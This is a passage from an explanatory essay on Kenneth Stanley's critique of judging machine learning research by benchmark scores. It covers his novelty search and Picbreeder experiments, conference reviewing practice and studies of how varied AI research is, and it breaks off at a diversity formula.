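# Kenneth Stanley's critique of benchmark-driven machine learning research

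## What Stanley says is wrong with judging research by benchmarks

Machine learning researchers compare their methods on benchmarks, which are fixed tasks with shared data and a score, such as the percentage of photographs in a set that a program labels correctly. Kenneth Stanley accepts using these scores to find out which method works best today. He objects to reviewers also using them to decide which new ideas other researchers get to hear about, because he argues that the ideas that lead furthest often score badly when they first appear.

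For his doctorate at the University of Texas at Austin, Stanley developed NEAT (NeuroEvolution of Augmenting Topologies), an algorithm that evolves neural networks over many generations and lets them grow more complex. A neural network is a web of simple computing units, and the strengths of the connections between them determine what it does. As a professor at the University of Central Florida, he and his student Joel Lehman developed novelty search, an algorithm that rewards behaviour for being new, whether or not it comes nearer to a goal. He co-founded Geometric Intelligence, a company that Uber bought and turned into Uber AI Labs, and later led the open-endedness team at OpenAI. Open-endedness is the capacity of a process, such as evolution, to keep producing new and more complex things without a final goal. He is now Senior Vice President of Open-Endedness at Lila Sciences, which builds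 AI systems and automated laboratories for scientific research, according to the company's *Kenneth Stanley, PhD*. He started a team there in 2025, and by September 2026 it had nine members, including Lehman, according to Lila Sciences' *What’s a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?* (2026).

In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, Stanley and Lehman (2015) generalize from their experiments to argue that people often reach ambitious goals only through work that did not aim at them. The book closes with a case study that applies this argument to AI research.

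### How a paper gets in

ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, was for years the best-known benchmark in computer vision. Researchers train a program on some of the photographs and test it on others. The best score anyone has reported so far is called the state of the art.

Machine learning researchers care more about conferences than about journals. A few other researchers review each submitted paper, and a senior researcher accepts or rejects it based on their reviews. A paper that proposes a new method usually includes a table comparing the method's scores with those of earlier methods, which a reviewer can check in a minute.

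In *Ken Stanley on Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, an episode of The Jim Rutt Show from his time at OpenAI, Stanley said that researchers who want a place at a leading conference have to beat the state of the art on something. A gain of a tenth of a percent is enough to give a paper a chance, he said, but a paper with no gain has almost none, and reviewers tell its author to run more experiments and come back. He was describing a tendency from experience and gave no counts of accepted and rejected papers. The rule is not absolute, since conferences also take papers that introduce a dataset or explain an old result.

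### The field as a search

Stanley designs search algorithms, and his critique rests on an analogy between search and research. Search, in the technical sense, means looking through a space of possible things, such as pictures, programs or robot controllers, for valuable ones. In research, the things are ideas, and a whole community does the searching. Thousands of people try out learning algorithms, publish some of them, and begin their next attempts from what others have published.

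A searcher usually chooses where to look next by setting an objective, a goal chosen in advance, and measuring progress towards it. The simplest algorithm of this kind is the hill-climber, which makes a small change, keeps it if the score rises, drops it if the score falls, and repeats. Eventually it reaches a local optimum, a point from which every small step lowers the score although better points exist elsewhere.

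Stanley's favourite illustration is a robot in a maze, guided only by a score that rises as it nears the exit. It walks towards the exit and ends up in a dead end, with the exit just behind the wall. To get out, it must turn round and walk away from the exit for a while, which lowers its score. He and Lehman call this deception, meaning that a rising score leads away from the goal because the steps needed to reach it do not score well. They hold that every hard problem is deceptive to some degree, because otherwise someone would already have solved it by following the score.

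The steps that do lead to the goal are stepping stones, findings that make later findings possible whether or not they resemble them. The standard example in FoAM's extracts from the book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* is the vacuum tube. Engineers built the first electronic computers out of vacuum tubes, but the people who developed the tubes were not thinking of computers. A committee that judged early vacuum tubes by their contribution to computing would have closed the project.

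The field's publication rule works like the hill-climber, with papers as the steps. Reviewers accept a new method if it beats the state of the art on some benchmark, and its score then becomes the new state of the art. Researchers look for their next ideas among variations on accepted methods. They drop a method that scores below the state of the art, so they never find the later methods that they could have reached only through it.

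An invented example shows how much could be lost. Suppose the state of the art on a benchmark is 90.0. Method A refines the leading method and scores 90.1, and the conference publishes it. Method B works on a different principle and scores 87.0. Its reviewers ask why anyone would use something three points worse, and they reject it. Now suppose that further refinements of A would never get past 90.6, while B's first successor would score 89 and its second 94. The field ends up at 90.6. Publishing B would not have been enough to prevent this, because its first successor would also score below the state of the art. Nobody finds out that 94 was possible, because nobody develops B further.

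That last feature makes the argument hard to test directly. The argument also rests on the somewhat doubtful assumption that an idea disappears when reviewers reject it. Stanley told Rutt that nobody hears of such work, but authors can post a manuscript online without any reviewer's consent, so method B would survive somewhere. It would probably lack attention, and the students and grants that attention brings. A milder claim, that rejected ideas lead to far less follow-up work than they deserve, is easier to believe, and the effect it describes would still cause most of the harm that concerns Stanley.

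Stanley argues that judging research by benchmarks does damage because an author with an interesting idea but no better score gets no hearing at all. A field could publish any number of 0.1-point gains without harm, as long as it also made room for the occasional idea that doesn't improve a score.

The book's case study describes two tests for research, one of which is beating a benchmark. According to Lorica's (2017) summary in *Effective mechanisms for searching the space of machine learning algorithms*, journal editors and conference organisers ask for either an empirical result showing that a new algorithm beats existing methods on some task, or a theoretical proof that it has desirable properties. Work that offers neither is neglected, and other researchers cannot build on it. Stanley thinks the proof test is older, and that benchmarks have come to dominate since deep learning (the use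 of neural networks with many layers) made the field so experimental.

Stanley extends his criticism to proofs. A proof is more certain than a half-point benchmark gain, but he argues that the certainty is about the wrong question. A theorem can establish that an algorithm converges, or that it beats another under stated conditions, without showing whether the line of work leads anywhere. A field that pursued only provable improvements would still never accept a step backward, so it could reach the same dead ends as one that follows benchmarks.

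The closest real example of method B in Stanley's interviews is the neural network. In Lux Capital's *The future of science in an age of spending cuts*, he recalled that many researchers in the 1980s and 1990s thought neural networks were finished. They said that training got stuck in local optima and that other statistical techniques, such as support vector machines, did better. A few researchers kept working on neural networks and eventually succeeded. The case supports Stanley's main point, that a method can trail for years and then overtake the others. But it is awkward for his critique of benchmarks, because a benchmark result finally convinced the sceptics, when a neural network beat the competition on ImageNet by a wide margin in 2012.

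Stanley finds it ironic that AI researchers judge research by benchmarks. Much of AI is the study of search, and its researchers have spent decades inventing ways for algorithms to escape local optima. Yet as a community, he told The Jim Rutt Show, they run their own search for ideas like the most naive algorithm in the textbook. The irony gives his argument some force, because these reviewers cannot claim to be unaware of the problem.

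### What a score spares the reviewer

Stanley thinks people who know better still judge research by scores because scores are comfortable. A reviewer can produce a respectable review by noting that one number exceeds another, or that a method was compared with Y but not Z, without saying whether the idea is interesting or how it relates to anything else. In interviews he often calls objectives a "security blanket", and he used the phrase with Lorica in 2017 about institutions in general. He has also pointed out that judging by scores takes little skill. "You don't need a degree to just measure something," he said in Farnam Street's *Kenneth Stanley*.

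The book describes an imaginary *Journal of AI Discovery*, a prestigious outlet where the best scientists in the field review papers and may discuss a paper's idea but not its results. They would have to say what the idea is and why anyone should care. Stanley concedes that this would be slower and more awkward than ordinary reviewing, but he thinks good scientists could do it and that the journal would print more interesting work than its rivals. When Rutt suggested that someone might start such a journal in every science, Stanley said he would enjoy that and that a conference would work too.

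Barring reviewers from mentioning results works as a thought experiment because it separates the quality of an idea from its results. As an actual review policy it has a flaw, because reviewers could not object to an idea that the paper's own experiments had shown to fail. Stanley's proposal for schools, from the same conversation, suggests a fix. He would replace standardised tests with a system in which teachers review each other's methods, and he would keep a minimal criterion to catch outright failure. Among the methods that met it, the reviewers would pick out whatever looked promising and pass it on. A journal could likewise require results to meet a low minimum and then judge the paper on its idea.

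Stanley argues that experts can judge whether an idea is interesting, by which he means that it opens new possibilities, whatever its score. He expects the objection that this is a matter of taste. A reviewer free to follow taste can favour friends, fashions and familiar names, whereas a benchmark treats an unknown student and a famous professor alike. Stanley answers that an expert's taste is not arbitrary. In Jim O'Shaughnessy's *The Trap of the Objective*, another podcast interview, he argued that it draws on everything a person has learned over decades. He said it may well rest on more information than a judgement about a distant goal, because people know their past but not what lies between them and the goal. He added that people who make celebrated accidental discoveries tend to have strong track records, which would be strange if they were merely lucky. On this view, a field wastes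 most of its researchers' years of training if it lets them report only numbers.

Stanley (2018) made the same case from his own work in *Art In The Sciences Of The Artificial*. He described how his subjective impression that an algorithm resonated with something in nature had led him to new algorithms and new ways of encoding networks, and he warned that progress may suffer if scientists cannot discuss such impressions openly. These examples come from a successful researcher, and researchers do not usually include hunches that led nowhere in their articles.

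The answer gives a reason to think expert taste carries information, but no reason to think reviewers will use it fairly, so it doesn't address favouritism. Experts who trained together may also share the same blind spots. Stanley acknowledged this second danger when he told Lux Capital that experienced researchers are often entrenched in current thinking, and that when a panel agrees on a proposal it is probably looking at the status quo. For funding, he floated one scheme in which each judge has very few votes but one vote may be enough, and another in which judges must give up something of their own to back a rival's project. Both would help an odd idea get funded despite a sceptical majority. The one-vote scheme would also help a friend's idea get funded, and he did not say how to prevent that.

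### A valid benchmark that nobody games

Many other people dislike benchmarks, mostly for reasons that differ from Stanley's. One common complaint is that a benchmark measures the wrong thing, as when a program scores well on reading comprehension by matching keywords. Another is that people game benchmarks, raising the score without improving what it stands for. Stanley and Lehman know the gaming complaint well. The extracts in FoAM include Campbell's law, a social scientist's rule that an indicator becomes more open to corruption the more people use it for decisions, and the story of a British bounty on cobras in India that led people to breed the snakes.

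If a benchmark measures the wrong thing, researchers can write a better one, and if people game it, the organisers can keep the test questions secret or replace them often. Stanley's criticism would still apply after both fixes. In his maze example, a robot is scored by its distance from the exit. The distance is accurate and the robot can't fake it, but the robot still ends up in a cul-de-sac because the distance doesn't show which way leads out. Similarly, a flawless benchmark would correctly show that method B is three points worse than method A, but that would still be a bad reason to abandon method B. Stanley and Lehman write that "accuracy doesn't necessarily help increase performance in a pursuit driven by objectives."

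So testing Stanley's critique requires evidence about where low-scoring ideas lead when people pursue them. His critique would not be answered by a better benchmark or supported by evidence of cheating on benchmarks.

### From reviewers to AI companies

Stanley has made this criticism for more than a decade, and for the first half of that time he blamed gatekeepers. He does so in the 2015 case study, the 2017 interview with Lorica and the conversation with Rutt. The hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk's *Professor Kenneth Stanley* (2021) described his message more broadly, saying he considers it dangerous to think that the field must improve its benchmarks every year. In a later episode, *Prof. KEN STANLEY 2.0*, they reported the positive side of his argument, that future progress depends on embracing more subjectivity.

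By the spring of 2025, when he spoke to Lux Capital, Stanley was focusing on the frontier laboratories, the companies that build the most capable AI models. He said these companies used to divide their resources among several teams with different approaches, until large language models proved so successful that they drew in nearly all the resources. He called this understandable and did not dispute that the breakthrough was real, but he worried that at some point sensible investment turns into over-optimisation. A laboratory that follows its benchmarks may end up at a local optimum while everything still appears to be going well. He took it as a sign of convergence that the heads of the laboratories all sounded alike.

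Stanley asked only for "a couple steps backward to move a few more steps forward", and said the new direction might well use language models. He would not say what that direction was, partly to keep his best ideas to himself and partly because his argument did not depend on it. He argued that complex problems are deceptive in general, so a laboratory should protect some work that has not yet produced results. That is difficult inside a company, because people on the contrarian project see their colleagues getting results and bonuses.

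The mechanism is different when the criticism moves from conferences to companies. Conference reviewers control publication, but a company controls salaries and computing power, so it can converge on one approach without reviewers. The claim also becomes harder to test, because "at some point" gives no date and progress towards a local optimum looks the same as progress towards the best solution until it stops.

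Stanley's later appearances add little about benchmarks. In O'Shaughnessy's interview he mostly criticized grant applications for requiring researchers to name their deliverables in advance, and the description of Night Science's *Why greatness cannot be planned with Kenneth Stanley* lists much the same themes. The Lila Sciences profile of September 2026 calls AI benchmarks the opposite of open-endedness, but the phrase is the profile writer's.

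O'Shaughnessy did draw out one newer idea that is relevant to scores. Stanley and his colleagues had compared neural networks that draw the same picture of a skull. People had bred one of them without aiming at a skull, and a single connection in it opened and closed the mouth. Another, trained by a standard method to reproduce the finished picture, had jumbled internal parts. The two would get the same score for the picture, but Stanley expects the tidy one to be a better starting point for new pictures. In *Why Greatness Cannot Be Interpolated*, Budd and Scarfe (2026) regard this shift towards internal structure as a deeper explanation of creativity than the one in the book. As a criticism of benchmarks, the idea is closer to the validity complaint, since the score misses something valuable.

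### Where Stanley accepts objectives

Stanley does not want people to give up goals, and he told The Jim Rutt Show that anyone who did would be a crank. He argues that objectives work when the goal is modest, which in the book's terms means about one stepping stone away. Getting lunch from the refrigerator is such a goal, and so is a software upgrade, which a company can plan and measure its progress on. Objectives fail for goals such as curing cancer or creating AI, where nobody knows the steps in between. By this standard, a benchmark is a good tool for making a known method faster or more accurate.

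He also admits that exploration is risky. It needs resources and a cushion against failure, and it may produce nothing. Someone with a particular problem has no reason to expect that following interesting ideas will solve it, though doing so may solve a different problem that nobody had thought of. Exploration also needs limits. He told Lux Capital that an AI laboratory need not pay for finger painting unless somebody can explain what it has to do with AI. He calls such limits constraints and distinguishes them from objectives, because they rule out some directions without choosing a destination. Search without constraints is random search, which he considers useless.

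These concessions make Stanley's position more reasonable but less definite, because it is usually clear only afterwards whether a goal was one stepping stone away or ten. The same paper can also serve both a modest goal and an ambitious one. A researcher may only want to raise a score from 90 to 91, while the field that rewards the extra point hopes to end up with something far more ambitious. Stanley therefore objects to requiring every idea to do well on a benchmark. He asks that some share of the field's attention and money go to work that would fail this requirement, but he has not said how large a share.

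## What experiments with search algorithms show

Stanley's distrust of scores grew out of experiments in which a program reached a goal more often without being rewarded for getting closer to it. The best known of these experiments use novelty search, the algorithm he developed with Lehman.

### How novelty search works

An ordinary evolutionary algorithm keeps a population of candidates, such as a few hundred neural networks that each steer a simulated robot. It tests every candidate, scores it by how near it came to the goal, and fills the next generation with slightly altered copies of the best. Novelty search changes only the score. The experimenter decides how to describe a candidate's behaviour, for instance by the spot where the robot stopped. The algorithm then compares that behaviour with the rest of the population and with an archive of past behaviours that were unusual when they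 first appeared. The score is the mean distance to the *k* most similar behaviours:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

Here $x$ is the new behaviour, $\mu_i$ is its *i*-th nearest neighbour, and dist is the experimenter's measure of how much two behaviours differ. A behaviour that scores above a threshold enters the archive, which makes the search less likely to return to similar behaviours. The goal does not affect the score, and the program checks whether it has been reached only to determine when to stop.

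In an invented example, robots start in the middle of a ten-metre corridor. The exit is just behind the wall at the ten-metre end, but the only door is at the other end. Earlier robots stopped at 7, 8 and 9 metres. Robot A now stops at 8.5 metres and robot B at 2 metres. A search for the exit ranks A above B because A is 1.5 metres from the exit and B is 8 metres away. Novelty search with *k* = 2 scores each robot by its average distance from its two nearest neighbours. A scores 0.5, because the robots at 8 and 9 metres are each half a metre away. B scores 5.5, because its nearest two are 5 and 6 metres away, so B becomes a parent. Once other robots have stopped at 1 and 2 metres, a robot that stops at 1.5 metres scores only 0.5, and the next high score goes to a robot that gets through the door.

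### The maze and the walking robot

In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) compared novelty search with search by distance to the exit in two simulated mazes. They evolved the robots' networks using NEAT with the same settings throughout, so only the reward differed. In a third set of runs, parents were picked at random. In the easier maze, novelty search and search by distance both succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average and search by distance about 56,000. In the harder maze, a robot had to go a long way from the exit before it could reach it. Novelty search solved that maze in 39 of 40 runs, search by distance in 3, and random selection in 4, so rewarding closeness to the exit worked no better than chance.

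Lehman and Stanley designed the hard maze to be deceptive, so the result proves that a search guided by an accurate score can fail, but not how common such problems are. Novelty search also depends on someone deciding which differences in behaviour count, and a poor decision can make it much less effective. Lehman and Stanley helped it by describing behaviour by the robot's final position, which is what matters in a maze. When they instead treated all robots at the same distance from the exit as identical, novelty search solved the hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

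In their second experiment, a simulated two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as it could. Its network could sense only whether each foot was touching the ground. Over 50 runs, novelty search produced robots that travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search covered 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search covered 6.8. Rewarding distance can favour a robot that falls a long way forward over one that swings its legs rhythmically but topples at once, even though walking needs that rhythm. This is better evidence for Stanley than the maze, which was designed with dead ends, because distance is naturally a misleading reward for learning to walk.

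Lehman and Stanley warned against concluding that novelty search is the better method. It has no tendency to refine a solution once it finds one, so they suggested using a search with an ordinary objective to improve what it finds. This fits Stanley's view that scores are suited to modest goals.

### Too much room

The same paper includes a result that counts against rewarding novelty everywhere. Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze, so that robots could wander into empty space. Novelty search then solved it in 5 of 100 runs and search by distance in 2, a difference that could easily be chance. A robot could earn a high score by stopping somewhere new outside the maze, without learning anything about walls.

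In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) later tested novelty search on mazes of varying difficulty. They generated 360 random mazes, whose shortest solutions ranged from 10 to 100 steps, and evolved small programs to steer through them. Novelty search solved more mazes, and harder ones, than search by distance did. But its success rate also fell as the mazes grew, and no method reliably solved many mazes with paths longer than 80 steps. Lehman and Stanley took this as tentative evidence that some specific goals are out of reach from a random start, whatever guides the search. Ignoring an ambitious goal is therefore not a reliable way to reach it, and at best leads to something else worth having.

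The 2026 *Review Essay* on Stanley and Lehman's book argues that the larger the space, the less likely novelty search is to find anything a person wants. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, add that a search for novelty alone can mistake noise for discovery, like a viewer who keeps watching television static because every frame is new. Lehman and Stanley's results partly answer the objection about size. Their robots still solved the enclosed maze when the description of behaviour grew from 2 numbers to 400, so novelty search can still work in a large space of behaviours if walls or physics limit what a robot can usefully do. Yet *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) concedes that novelty search "becomes lost in unrestricted domains", and proposes having a person direct the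 search.

Stanley's fuller answer is that novelty was always a stand-in. In the book passages that FoAM collected, he and Lehman call it "a rough shortcut for identifying interestingness". A computer can measure how different two behaviours are but lacks an expert's sense of what might open new possibilities, so they used the closest substitute they could program. This answers the objection, but it also means that the maze results support only half of what Stanley says about research. They show that a score can mislead, and the evidence that human judgement does better has to come from a different experiment.

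### Picbreeder

Picbreeder was a website, launched in 2008, where people bred pictures. A user saw 15 pictures, chose one or more as parents, and got a new set of variations. A small neural network generated each picture by calculating the brightness of each point from its coordinates, and NEAT altered these networks from one generation to the next. Users could publish pictures for anyone else to continue breeding. Nobody set a common goal, and users who set out to breed a particular thing often found the site frustrating. Still, the community produced recognisable faces, butterflies and cars, as well as a recognisable skull whose ancestors looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish.

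In *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* (2011), Woolley and Stanley then tested whether the same algorithm could find six of these pictures again when given them as targets. They replaced the human user with a score for resemblance to the target, raised the population from 15 to 150, and ran each search for up to 30,000 generations.

| Target picture | Generations it took on Picbreeder | Runs that reached it, out of 20 |
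|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 |
| Skull | 74 | 0 |

Users had looked at roughly 1,100 pictures along the skull's line of descent before it emerged, while a failed run produced up to 4.5 million candidates. Woolley and Stanley argued that a better measure of resemblance would have made matters worse, because the early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye and it would have rejected them sooner. Even the runs that succeeded in reproducing the crescent produced networks with about 26 connections on average, compared with 7 in the original.

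The comparison between Picbreeder users and the algorithm is less fair than it looks. Users published nearly 10,000 pictures, and the experimenters picked their targets from among them. The algorithm failed unless it reproduced the skull, but no user had to produce one. Woolley and Stanley recognised this and noted that a person who tried to breed the skull again from scratch would almost certainly fail too. They replied that an algorithm should get credit for producing interesting things in general, since the same organism never evolved twice in nature either. That is a reasonable way to judge a search, but it is not the standard the experiment applied to the algorithm. The experiment shows that resemblance to the skull is a bad guide to breeding one, but not that people without a goal would beat a goal-driven search at a task set for both in advance.

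### The same skull from gradient descent

The failure also depended on the algorithm. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), Kumar, Clune, Lehman, Stanley and colleagues set the skull as a target for stochastic gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. Gradient descent calculates how each connection contributes to the error and adjusts all of them slightly to reduce it. It reproduced the skull, helped by a starting structure taken from the original network. The researchers had rearranged that structure into regular layers and given it random connection strengths. When they left the structure as NEAT had grown it, gradient descent failed.

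This seriously limits the older result. Modern machine learning relies on gradient descent, which reached the target here just by reducing the distance to it. A goal that is deceptive for random mutation may not be deceptive for a method that can calculate which way to move.

Kumar and his co-authors then compared the insides of the two networks, the comparison Stanley described to O'Shaughnessy. In the original, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists, so the same parts of the network produce most of both halves of the skull. Changing one connection can make the skull wink. In the trained copy, symmetry appears only at the output, and changing any connection smears the picture. They call the copy's internal structure a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because separate parts of the network represent a single idea, such as symmetry, and entangled because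 parts that should be independent interfere with each other. They hypothesize that training towards a fixed objective tends to produce this disorder in large AI models too, and that the disorder hampers creativity and further learning.

The evidence for large models is much weaker. Kumar and colleagues note that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add up pencils and pens but not chickens and ducks, as if it had learned to count separately for each kind of object. GPT-4 could do both, but its answers alone don't show whether it had merged the two skills or simply covered more cases. Kumar and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis and leave open whether more data would fix the problem. They also don't know how much of the original network's tidiness came from the lack of a goal and how much from NEAT's practice of starting with small networks. The bloated crescents are some evidence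 for the first explanation, because NEAT produced those too, when it was given a target.

### Picbreeder without people

If the absence of a goal were enough, it should not matter much who chooses. For *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness*, Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Picbreeder and replaced its users with vision-language models, AI models that handle both pictures and text. The models, mostly Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, had no target. In each run, they spent 2,000 sessions choosing which pictures to breed from, publishing and rating pictures, and continuing from one another's work.

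In the basic set-up, the models kept returning to the same few pictures and published dozens of near-copies. On a measure of how much an archive's pictures differ in appearance, the human archive scored 0.681, the models 0.614, and a version that chose everything at random 0.612. The models did better than chance at producing recognisable objects, but people did better still. Earle and his co-authors also used written instructions to give the models different personalities. Ten personalities did not help. One, which was searching for the dry red of terracotta clay, filled its part of the archive with red squares. A thousand personalities raised the score for appearance to 0.665 and slightly surpassed the human archive on variety of meaning. But between 10 and 20 per cent of the pictures in those archives were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues liken these patterns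 to images that fool computer vision systems, so part of the gain may be an artefact of the measurement.

The experiment supports Stanley's insistence that someone has to choose well, as well as his worry about panels that agree. It also points to a risk in the journal he imagines, where reviewers would judge by taste, because the models shared the same taste and converged even without a benchmark.

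### From algorithms to a research community

To apply these results to machine learning research, Stanley's argument has to treat the field as a search algorithm. Researchers and their current ideas correspond to the population, the published literature to the archive, and reviewers to the selection step that decides which candidates reproduce. A benchmark score corresponds to a robot's distance from the exit. If reviewers select by that score, the field should get stuck as the robots did.

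Picbreeder resembles a research field more closely than the maze does, since its users had their own tastes and built on each other's published pictures. But it had no reviewers, so anyone could publish, and the home page drew attention to pictures with high ratings or many descendants. In the maze, a candidate that fails selection is gone, whereas authors can leave a rejected paper online as a preprint, so reviewers' mistakes are easier to reverse.

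A field also has many benchmarks at once. A method that does badly on photographs may do well on speech, and speech researchers will keep working on it. Lehman and Stanley list technology and mathematics among the searches that succeed because people pursue different and conflicting objectives rather than a single shared one. That view is hard to reconcile with treating machine learning as one hill-climber. Stanley could fairly reply that a new idea may do worse than existing methods on every benchmark, and *Abandoning Objectives* notes that algorithms with several objectives can still go astray. Even so, an unusual method has more chances to survive when a field has more benchmarks.

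Once methods perform well on a benchmark, researchers write a harder one, usually just beyond what current methods can do. Similarly, in evolutionary computation, an experimenter can lead a population through a series of graded tasks. Lehman and Stanley object that whoever designs the series must already know the stepping stones. Benchmark writers don't know them, but they can see which problem is next within reach, and Stanley accepts objectives for goals about one step away. The remaining disagreement is whether a long chain of modest goals can lead to an ambitious result, which experiments using a maze with a fixed exit cannot settle.

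The robots evolved through random mutations, whereas researchers can reason about what to try next. A researcher may know that a method scored badly because the dataset was small, and can argue that it will improve with more data. Stanley thinks such foresight extends only a step or so, and his best evidence is the frustration of Picbreeder users. This is weak evidence about scientists, however, because the users could only pick among random variations and had no theory of how a network drew its picture.

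Testing an idea also takes far longer in research than in a simulator. Novelty search needed about 35,000 attempts on average to solve the hard maze, which a simulator can run quickly, but one research idea can take a student a year. No field has the resources to try everything that is merely different, so far more would depend on experts, who had no role in the maze experiments, to choose which low-scoring ideas to pursue.

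## What the publication record of machine learning shows

In machine learning, conference reviewers are the experts who choose which new ideas get attention, and Stanley says they choose by benchmark score. Part of this claim is easy to check, because conferences publish their reviewer instructions and authors tend to stress what they expect reviewers to reward.

### What conferences ask for

NeurIPS and ICML, two of the field's most prestigious conferences, do not require a state-of-the-art result. In its 2026 guidelines, NeurIPS asks reviewers to judge a paper's quality, clarity, significance and originality. A paper can be significant because it handles a difficult task better than earlier work, advances understanding or offers unique data. Theory papers need no experiments. Authors may also submit a paper as "Concept & Feasibility", a category for highly novel ideas that are too big to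 validate in one paper, or as "Negative Results". NeurIPS also asks that competitions, which produce rankings by design, offer scientific insight and "not just a leaderboard".

The reviewing rules leave more room for odd ideas than Stanley's account suggests, but a low benchmark score is still a problem for an author. NeurIPS holds concept papers to a high standard and expects strong support for their claims. ICML tells its reviewers that a modest improvement can matter if it opens new directions, but it also lists "weak evaluation" as a reason to reject a paper. An author whose method trails by three points can look beaten if they report the comparison, and leaving it out can look careless. The instructions also show only what the organisers want, and a tired reviewer may still judge a paper by its benchmark scores.

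Authors write as if scores mattered. In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied the 100 most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. They read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, and marked every sentence that presented a quality as desirable. They marked performance in 96 of the papers, quantitative evidence in 85 and novelty in 77. Authors write conference papers to win over reviewers, as Birhane and colleagues point out, so the figures are a fair guide to what authors think reviewers want.

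They are a poorer guide to how reviewers judge papers. The sample contains no rejected papers, and authors can praise a method's performance without beating the state of the art. A direct test would compare accepted and rejected papers that were equally original but had different benchmark scores.

### The exaptation tax

*Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* (Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2026) is the most developed recent argument on Stanley's side. Its authors include Stanley's long-time collaborator Joel Lehman; Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook; and the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan. Stanley is not an author, but the paper cites the book he wrote with Lehman. ICML accepted it as a position paper, meaning one that argues for a view. Because ICML tells reviewers of position papers not to comment on whether they agree, the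 acceptance does not show that the field has come to agree with Stanley.

In biology, an exaptation is a trait that evolved for one function and later served another. For example, jaw bones in the ancestors of early mammals became bones of the middle ear. Similarly, in AI, engineers developed graphics processing units (GPUs) to draw images quickly, and researchers later used them to train large neural networks. An idea can be reused this way only if it survives until someone needs it. Lotfi and colleagues argue that fewer such ideas survive when one selection rule dominates a field, and they call this loss an exaptation tax.

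One way benchmarks can slow a field is by requiring a lot of work before a new method can compete with a mature one. A mature method has years of tuning, software and suitable hardware behind it, and the inventors of a new one must rebuild much of this before their scores look respectable. Researchers had tried neural networks for translation by 1997, but statistical methods stayed ahead until computing power, data and training techniques had improved enough for neural systems to win on the benchmarks. Lotfi and colleagues accept that benchmarks eventually confirmed the better method, and claim only that selecting by benchmark can delay such a change.

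Stanley's stepping stones score badly when they first appear, whereas many exapted ideas served their original purpose well. GPUs were always successful as graphics hardware, so their history provides little evidence about whether a field should keep ideas that score badly. Ideas that had to overcome poor or unconvincing results provide better evidence.

### Neural networks and their rivals

Like Stanley, Lotfi and colleagues cite the years around 2000, when many researchers left neural networks for support vector machines, which classify data by drawing the widest possible boundary between categories. They call the switch sensible on the benchmarks of the day but misleading in the long run. The example is awkward for a critique of benchmarks, because a benchmark result in 2012 brought the sceptics back to neural networks.

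The reason neural networks trailed raises a further difficulty. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, note that many of the key concepts dated from the 1950s and 1980s but had to wait for the hardware, software and data of the 2010s. If so, the old benchmarks ranked the methods correctly for the computers that researchers had. More enthusiasm for neural networks in 1998 might not have brought the breakthrough much sooner, since the crucial chips came from the video game industry. But if nobody had continued the research, there would have been little to run on those chips. Factors other than benchmark scores may also have influenced the field. *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) argues that types of model, such as support vector machines, organise machine learning research, and that social and political values help to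 shape it.

Lotfi and colleagues also use the long short-term memory network, or LSTM, as an example of work that needs protection. Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber published this neural network for sequences such as speech in 1997, and it gathered citations slowly for a decade before companies built voice assistants on it. The paper had passed peer review, and its problem was that few researchers followed it up. This fits the milder version of Stanley's claim, that unfashionable ideas get less follow-up work than they deserve, and it puts more of the blame on researchers' choice of projects than on reviewers.

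### The reviews of a famous paper

A better-documented case is the generative adversarial network, or GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (2014), by Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, introduced it as a way of making artificial pictures. A GAN consists of two neural networks that improve by competing with each other. One turns random numbers into pictures, and the other is trained to distinguish these pictures from real photographs.

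In the GAN paper, Goodfellow and colleagues said only that they did not claim their sample pictures were better than those from existing methods. Lotfi and colleagues describe this more broadly, as a disclaimer of any superiority over existing methods. The GAN paper also included a table of scores estimating how probable real test pictures were under each model. The GAN ranked first of four on handwritten digits, with 225 against 214 for the runner-up. On faces it ranked second, with 2,057 against 2,110, a gap within the margin of error.

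The conference, then called NIPS, has published the three reviews. One reviewer found the experiments "pretty basic" but the idea interesting and apparently new, and recommended acceptance. Another also liked the idea, but criticized the treatment of earlier work, found the results hard to judge without direct comparisons to the state of the art, and thought the paper perhaps not yet strong enough. The third called the scores competitive and wanted tests on real tasks. In reply, the authors pointed out that their datasets were at least as demanding as those in four recent NIPS and ICML papers. The conference accepted the paper, which became one of the most cited in machine learning.

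One reviewer reasoned much as Stanley says reviewers do, and the GAN paper was accepted anyway. This is weak evidence that the system works, though, because GANs had competitive results, unlike the hypothetical method B, which scored three points below its rival. If all three reviewers had shared the second one's doubts, the paper might have been sent back for another year of experiments, and few people outside the group would have known.

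### Measuring a narrower field

A handful of famous cases cannot show how often a field loses something, so Lotfi and colleagues turn to larger studies. The most relevant is by Klinger and colleagues, who measured how varied AI research was. They took AI papers from an online repository of preprints up to August 2020, and used a program to sort them into topics by the words that occurred together in their abstracts. One of their measures, known as Rao-Stirling diversity, combines how evenly papers are spread with how different the topics are:

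$$D=\sum_{i<j} p_i\,p_j\,d_{ij}$$

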